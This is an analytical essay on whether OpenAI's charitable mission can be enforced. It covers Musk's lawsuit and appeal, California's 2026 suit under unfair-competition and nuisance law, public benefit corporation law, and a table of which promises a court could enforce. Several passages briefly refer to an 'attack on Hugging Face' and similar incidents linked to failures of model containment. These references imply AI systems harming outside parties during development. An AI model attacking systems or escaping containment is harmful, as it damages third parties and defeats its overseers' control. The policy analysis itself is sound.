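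An expert witness traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's $38 million in donations, about 3,500 times the amount he gave. Musk asked the court to direct the $134 billion to a charitable trust, undo the for-profit structure and remove Altman from the board. If the Foundation had received the money, it would have added about 80% to its wealth at the end of 2025, but the Foundation might also have lost much of the company that produced that wealth.

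Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled as of early December 2026. Appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact, and the judge said substantial evidence supported this one. If Musk won, the most likely result would be another trial.

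The case is discouraging for anyone who wants to stop an organisation from drifting from its mission. If a donor had sued in 2019, OpenAI would have replied that it was still a small research laboratory with capped profits and a nonprofit board in charge. By the time the company was worth hundreds of billions of dollars, it was too late to sue. A mission can change in small steps, none of which may look serious enough to justify a lawsuit.

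Musk was also an awkward person to enforce a charity's mission. California's attorney general declined to join his suit in April 2025, saying that Musk had not shown that joining would benefit the public and seemed to want OpenAI's charitable assets for his own purposes (Reuters, *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). Two months earlier, Musk had led a $97 billion bid for control of OpenAI. His lawyer replied that Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if its nonprofit structure stayed as it was.

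### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the Foundation and OpenAI Group on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. He already had a signed memorandum with OpenAI about safety, but he sued under two general laws, one against unfair competition and one against public nuisances. In the complaint's opening paragraphs, he accuses OpenAI of endangering the public and misleading people about its safeguards, and he does not mention the mission or the memorandum.

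California's unfair competition law covers business practices that are unlawful, unfair or likely to deceive people. The state doesn't have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that a customer lost money. The state can compare what OpenAI told the public about its testing with what OpenAI did. A public nuisance unreasonably interferes with a right the whole community shares, such as clean water, and a court can order whoever is responsible to end the nuisance.

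A claim under the memorandum would have been harder to prove. To show a breach of its central safety rule, Bonta would have needed minutes or private messages showing that directors put investors' money ahead of the mission. He alleges that OpenAI has already stonewalled his investigation.

The general laws also offer stronger remedies than the memorandum, which sends disputes to the San Francisco Superior Court but sets no penalties. Under the unfair competition law, a court can impose up to $2,500 for each violation. If the court counted one violation for each of 100,000 misled customers, the maximum would be $250 million. Boone reports that Bonta also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct he describes.

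There may be simpler explanations. Different senior lawyers in Bonta's office signed the memorandum and the complaint, and each team may have used the law it knows best. A claim for breach would also have embarrassed Bonta, who said in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that he had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized".

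The attorney general can still use the memorandum later. Both sides reserved their rights in other litigation when they signed it, and he stated that he waived none of his own. Evidence from the November case might provide the proof that a charity-law claim now lacks.

The nuisance claim is the less certain of the two. Hugging Face is a single company, so OpenAI could argue that the attack did not harm the public as a whole. Bonta anticipates this argument by alleging similar attacks on code databases, public information websites and foreign governments' health records. Courts have disagreed about how broadly nuisance law applies. California cities and counties won a case against makers of lead paint, who settled for $305 million in 2019, but Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids in 2021.

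OpenAI says that the suit appears to single it out for an industry-wide problem, and that it will keep working with Bonta on safety standards for every lab. It has also asked California's governor to strengthen the state's AI safety law with shutdown controls and independent audits, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. OpenAI's objection to being singled out has some merit, given the similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta, but it doesn't address the allegation that OpenAI misdescribed its own safeguards.

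Any fine Bonta won against OpenAI Group would reduce the value of the Foundation's assets, which he is also responsible for protecting. If the Foundation owned 20% of the company, it would bear about $200 million of a $1 billion penalty. An order to improve containment would do more for the mission than a large fine, and would cost the Foundation less.

Other states can bring similar cases, although they have no authority over OpenAI as a charity. At least eight were already suing over harm to ChatGPT's users. Florida's attorney general, for example, brought claims for deceptive practices and public nuisance and wants to hold Altman personally liable. In October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, demanded documents on safety from OpenAI and Anthropic. Consumer law therefore has many more potential enforcers than the mission does, and it also applies to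 companies that never promised to benefit humanity.

### Whether the mission is too vague to breach

Critics of missions like OpenAI's can point out that almost any decision could "benefit all of humanity" on some theory. For example, a lab could defend releasing a model quickly because people get its benefits sooner, or delaying it because the delay protects them. A judge has no expertise in choosing between the two and would normally defer to the directors.

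OpenAI's defenders can reply that its purpose had to be broad because nobody knew in 2015 what AGI would look like. A charity founded to build safe game-playing agents would have needed permission from a court or its directors to work on language models. Charity law has long allowed purposes as broad as the relief of poverty, and judges can still recognise a breach when directors spend the charity's money on themselves.

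Both sides are right about different kinds of breach. A court can use the mission to stop the Foundation from handing its shares to Altman or selling its control for a token price. The mission is of very little help in judging the most important decisions, such as how much risk to accept in training a new model. *Holt* was an easier case because osteopathy is a particular kind of medicine, so the trustees could tell a judge exactly what the college was about to stop teaching.

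OpenAI has also been vaguer than the uncertainty about AGI justifies. The founders couldn't specify a technology because of that uncertainty, but the directors can still set standards as they learn more. They could define an unacceptable risk for the next model and revise the definition every year.

### Whether a public benefit corporation is only a cover

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told the attorneys general in 2025 that OpenAI had clearly been functioning as a for-profit company since at least November 2023, with the nonprofit as "little more than a rubber stamp". It asked them to dissolve the nonprofit and put the value of its assets to charitable use. Dissolution would have secured the money for charity but given up any hope of nonprofit control over the company, whereas Not For Private Gain called above all for keeping that control.

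The law on PBCs gives Public Citizen's argument some support. Under OpenAI's old structure, the company's operating agreement gave its duty to the mission "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit", according to *What OpenAI told California's attorney general*. But under section 365, OpenAI Group could act exactly like an ordinary company on prices, advertising or hiring for years without its directors breaching their duty.

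OpenAI argues that capital is a means to the mission. In its letter to California, OpenAI (2025) said it had changed its structure to pursue the mission amid intense competition from companies seeking private gain. The cost of computing makes this argument plausible.

However, the same argument would justify raising any amount of money on any terms. If capital is only a means, OpenAI should be willing to turn down an investment whose conditions would hurt the mission. The 2019 agreement with investors set such a limit, and OpenAI later removed it because investors disliked it. A good test would be for the Foundation to name, before the stock market listing, the rights it would not give up at any price.

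The criticism is weakest on safety, where ordinary companies have no equivalent of OpenAI's mission-only rule or its committee's power to halt a release. The committee has requested delays, which is modest evidence that the structure has some effect, though some ordinary companies also delay products they consider unsafe.

### Whether a charity can control a company

Another objection is that combining a charity with a company makes no sense, because the same people can't serve the public and investors at once. The *OpenAI Report Card* says it was "never realistic" to expect OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profits under this arrangement.

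Hybrids of nonprofits and companies do work elsewhere. The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark owns about 28% of the drug maker Novo Nordisk but controls about 77% of the votes. Its ownership share is close to the OpenAI Foundation's share of OpenAI Group in 2025. Novo Nordisk has been very successful while having other investors, and the foundation is one of the world's richest.

The comparison favours OpenAI only partly. Part of the Danish foundation's stated purpose is to provide a stable basis for its companies' business, so what is good for Novo Nordisk is usually good for the foundation. OpenAI's mission could require it to stop training a model, help a competitor or forgo most of its revenue. The hybrid is coherent in ordinary years, when the mission and commercial goals agree. It would fail if they conflicted and the directors had no practical way to choose the mission. Whether they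 could choose it depends more on the board's independence than on the legal form.

### Whether the 2025 concessions show that charity law works

OpenAI's change of plans in 2025 is the best evidence that somebody can enforce its mission. The company had wanted to end the nonprofit's control, but agreed to keep it after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, whose permission an ordinary company would not have needed.

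The attorneys general won these concessions without a trial. OpenAI needed to finish the restructuring soon, partly because SoftBank, a large investor, could reduce its investment if the change was not complete by the end of the year. A lawsuit from either state could have delayed it well past that deadline. Charity law had force because an attorney general could delay a change that OpenAI needed.

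That bargaining power shrank when the deal closed. A judge might have stopped the restructuring beforehand, but would be very reluctant to take apart a company worth $1.25 trillion after thousands of people had bought shares in good faith. The planned stock market listing gives the attorneys general another opportunity, since buyers of new shares dislike unresolved lawsuits. The EyesOnOpenAI coalition urged Bonta to revisit the agreement for this reason in May 2026. The Economic Security Project reported that Teri Olle of Economic Security California, a coalition member, called the unresolved questions "a potential liability" for current and future investors.

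### What makes a promise enforceable

The mission sentence and the conditions in the memorandum differ mainly in how easily a judge could recognise a breach:

| Promise | Clear breach | Where the evidence is | What a court could order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | Only extreme cases | Nowhere until AGI has had its effects | Hard to say |
| Consider only the mission on safety issues | Directors chose investors' returns over safety | Minutes, messages and testimony | A new decision without the forbidden reason |
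| Continue to reduce risks to teenagers | OpenAI stops trying | Partly public | More protection, though the court would have to decide how much |
| Report publicly on the mission every year | No report | Public | Publication |
| Add a second Foundation-only director within a year | No such director on 28 October 2026 | Public | An appointment |
| Warn the attorney general 21 days before giving up control | No warning | His own files | Suspension of the deal |

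The promises near the bottom name a person or body that must act, specify an act that either happens or doesn't, and usually set a deadline. OpenAI kept the promise about the director. It has a stronger excuse for the missing annual report because the report has no due date.

The 21-day notice period begins only when the attorney general has received all the material facts, so OpenAI can't start it with a vague letter. He can also hire experts to examine the transaction, and the Foundation must pay their reasonable costs. But he can't veto the deal himself and would have to persuade a judge to stop it. The money for experts covers reviews of these transactions, not day-to-day supervision of safety.

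A lab can also keep specific promises and still fail its mission. OpenAI could appoint two independent directors, publish a report every year and give notice of every transaction while its models became more dangerous. Rules written in 2025 may also not fit the systems of 2030. A broad mission covers cases that nobody foresaw, so it works best combined with specific rules, which courts can interpret in light of the mission.

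Some protections don't need a judge. If the Safety and Security Committee has to approve a release, the company can't release the model until it persuades the committee. But when directors have only promised to consider the mission, a critic has to find out what they considered, get into court and prove it, and by then the model may have been in use for years.

Before OpenAI lists its shares, the attorneys general could ask it to make more of its promises subject to approvals of this kind. For example, OpenAI could be required to get the committee's approval for large training runs and tests of dangerous abilities, as well as for releases. This would cover the stage at which the Hugging Face attack happened. The attorneys general could also ask for a fixed date for the annual report and an explicit right for the Foundation-only directors to go to court. OpenAI would have to agree to any change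 in the memorandum, and it is more likely to agree while it still needs the attorneys general not to interfere.
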